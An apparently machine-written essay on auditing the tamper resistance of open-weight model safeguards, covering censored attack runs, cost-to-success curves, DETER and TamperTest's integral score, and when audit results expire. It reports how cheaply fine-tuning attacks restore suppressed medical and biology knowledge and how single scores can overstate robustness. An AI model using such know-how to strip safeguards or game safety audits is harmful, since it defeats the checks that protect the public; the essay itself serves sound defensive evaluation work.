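Auditors should report a run that uses its whole budget without success as "not by this budget". Statisticians call such a result censored, and medical researchers use the same term for the survival times of patients still alive at the end of a trial. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues write "> 500" or "> 1000" for these runs.

A censored run is one that reached the update limit without succeeding. Averaging it as if it had succeeded at the last step can hide a fast attack. In the February paper, three runs against the unlearning method GradDiff, at one learning rate, took 223 updates on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with two runs that succeeded after about 80 updates and one that hit the 510-update limit. The 80 updates would matter more to an attacker than the average, because they show how quickly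 the attack can work.

A cost-to-success curve avoids this problem. The horizontal axis shows the cost of a run in tokens or dollars, and the vertical axis shows the share of runs that have succeeded by that cost. Each attack gets its own curve, which ends where testing ended. If a share p(c) of runs succeeds by cost c, an attacker who stops each run at c and starts again after a failure will spend about

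c / p(c)

before succeeding. Suppose 10% of runs succeed by $24 and 60% by $240. Repeated short runs would cost about $240 on average and full runs about $400, so the less reliable attack is cheaper. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

*DETER* clearly reports how many tokens a successful attack needs, using the learning rate and schedule that most favour the attacker for each model. Among models with about a billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with DETER's suppression method needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The paper acknowledges that every method failed within the budget and that these budgets are small. At the efficiency and price of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the 2.09-million-token attack would cost about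 24 cents.

An audit's result also depends on the choice of threshold. Even after the suppressed model caught up at predicting medical text, it did worse than the filtered model on medical questions. An auditor should publish scores from throughout the attack so readers can apply their own threshold.

A useful report of a pass might read: "None of 40 fine-tuning runs, at eight learning rates with five seeds each, reached 57% within 305 million tokens. The same search defeated an older safeguard in 30 of 40 runs." It would then list the attacks the auditor didn't try.

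### A single score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, summarise an attack in one number. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step fine-tuning attack and calculate

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and T is the length of the attack. The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores imply it. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model can't score well by being safe but useless.

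The score depends on when a model's safety collapses, which before-and-after tests don't measure. Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.75 and end at 0.35, with capability at 0.6 throughout. If safety collapses at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.23.

But the score doesn't show whether a model resists tampering or just lacks hazardous knowledge. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering, had the highest score of the 11 models, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest its high-quality synthetic training data may have made it robust, but any model that knows little biology will also score well on safety. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score about 0.19, more than TAR's 0.145. TAR averaged 8% on hazardous questions and 14% on general ones, both well below the 25% expected from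 guessing, so it was probably failing to give valid answers.

Small differences in the score also mean little. A Llama model with latent adversarial training beat an undefended one by 0.005, while changing the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The score averages over four attacks, although a real attacker needs only the best one. It can roughly summarize the results alongside the full curves, but an auditor shouldn't pass a model on the score alone.

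### When a result expires

A successful attack on a released model doesn't go out of date. The model's files stay the same, so the attack will never need more tokens, although its dollar cost may change with compute rental prices. A failed attack's result also stays true of that attack, but the conclusion that a real attacker with the same budget would fail does go out of date.

An auditor should reconsider a passed audit when somebody breaks a similar safeguard, publishes data the attacker lacked, or releases a tool that makes the attacker's search easier. The result also matters much less once somebody uploads a working copy of the model without the safeguard, or another developer releases an equally capable model that lacks one.

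Better AI agents are another reason to test again. Claude took 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK that two years of human review had missed, so later agents may find weaknesses that current ones miss. An audit report should name the agents the testers used, and the developer should pay for a new search when clearly stronger ones appear. The report should also set a date for the next review, in case none of these events happens or nobody notices one.
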